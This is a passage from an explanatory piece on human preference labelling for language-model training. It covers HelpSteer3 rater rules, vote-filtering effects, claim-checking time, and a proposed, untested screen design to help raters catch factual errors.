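The cheapest change is to tell raters what matters. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons made under detailed rules. Raters score each answer separately for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and tick a box if it contains incorrect information. They then choose between the answers, and the rules rank the grounds for choosing:

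1. overall helpfulness
2. correctness and completeness
3. clarity, including useful formatting
4. length, normally only to break a tie
5. complexity, also only to break a tie

Raters may search the web but may not use AI tools. They should not reward length or technical wording for its own sake. When both answers are correct, the clearer one should win, which is consistent with part of the real-quality explanation.

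If the rater misses an error, the answers about Mercury and Venus would seem equally correct on any point the rater had not checked, and under the rules the rater would choose the clearer one. A conscientious rater could therefore follow every instruction and still give the higher rating to a fluent answer that is wrong.

Of the raters' written reasons, 49.4% included a word related to correctness, 49.5% included one related to clarity, and 31.2% mentioned length or detail. These counts don't measure whether the raters were right, and the correctness words include "understand" and "information". Wang and colleagues did not compare raters who had the rules with raters who had none. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also had instructions to check facts but still reported far too few errors.

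Wang and colleagues' method of combining votes could also remove the most careful one. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three votes closest to one another. This removes careless outliers, but if one rater in five looks up the temperature of Venus and the other four don't, the informed vote may be the outlier. The researchers acknowledge that this filter partly explains the very high agreement between raters (0.89, where 1 is perfect). Before discarding an outlying vote, they could check whether the rater had ticked the box for incorrect information. This would be a sensible precaution, though it is untested.

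### Choosing which claims to check

Checking takes a long time even with the best-supported designs. In Jain and colleagues' comparison of kinds of help, raters averaged about 14 sentences an hour, or more than four minutes each. At that rate, checking an answer with ten factual sentences would take over 40 minutes, and checking a pair of such answers would take nearly an hour and a half.

A rating screen therefore has to select which claims raters check. The following design is an inference from these experiments, and nobody has tested it on preference labels. The screen would find claims on which the two answers conflict, as DxHF does, and show quoted evidence beside them without an AI verdict. Raters would say which claim was correct before choosing the better answer, and either verdict would take the same amount of work. In the planets example, they would have to check only one fact.

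This would miss any mistake that both answers share. To find such mistakes, the screen could also show evidence on one randomly chosen claim that both answers make. If the two answers shared ten claims and one was false, the screen would show evidence on the false claim only 10% of the time. But across 1,000 such pairs it would do so about 100 times, enough for a developer to estimate how often raters accept a false claim that nothing else on the screen contradicts.
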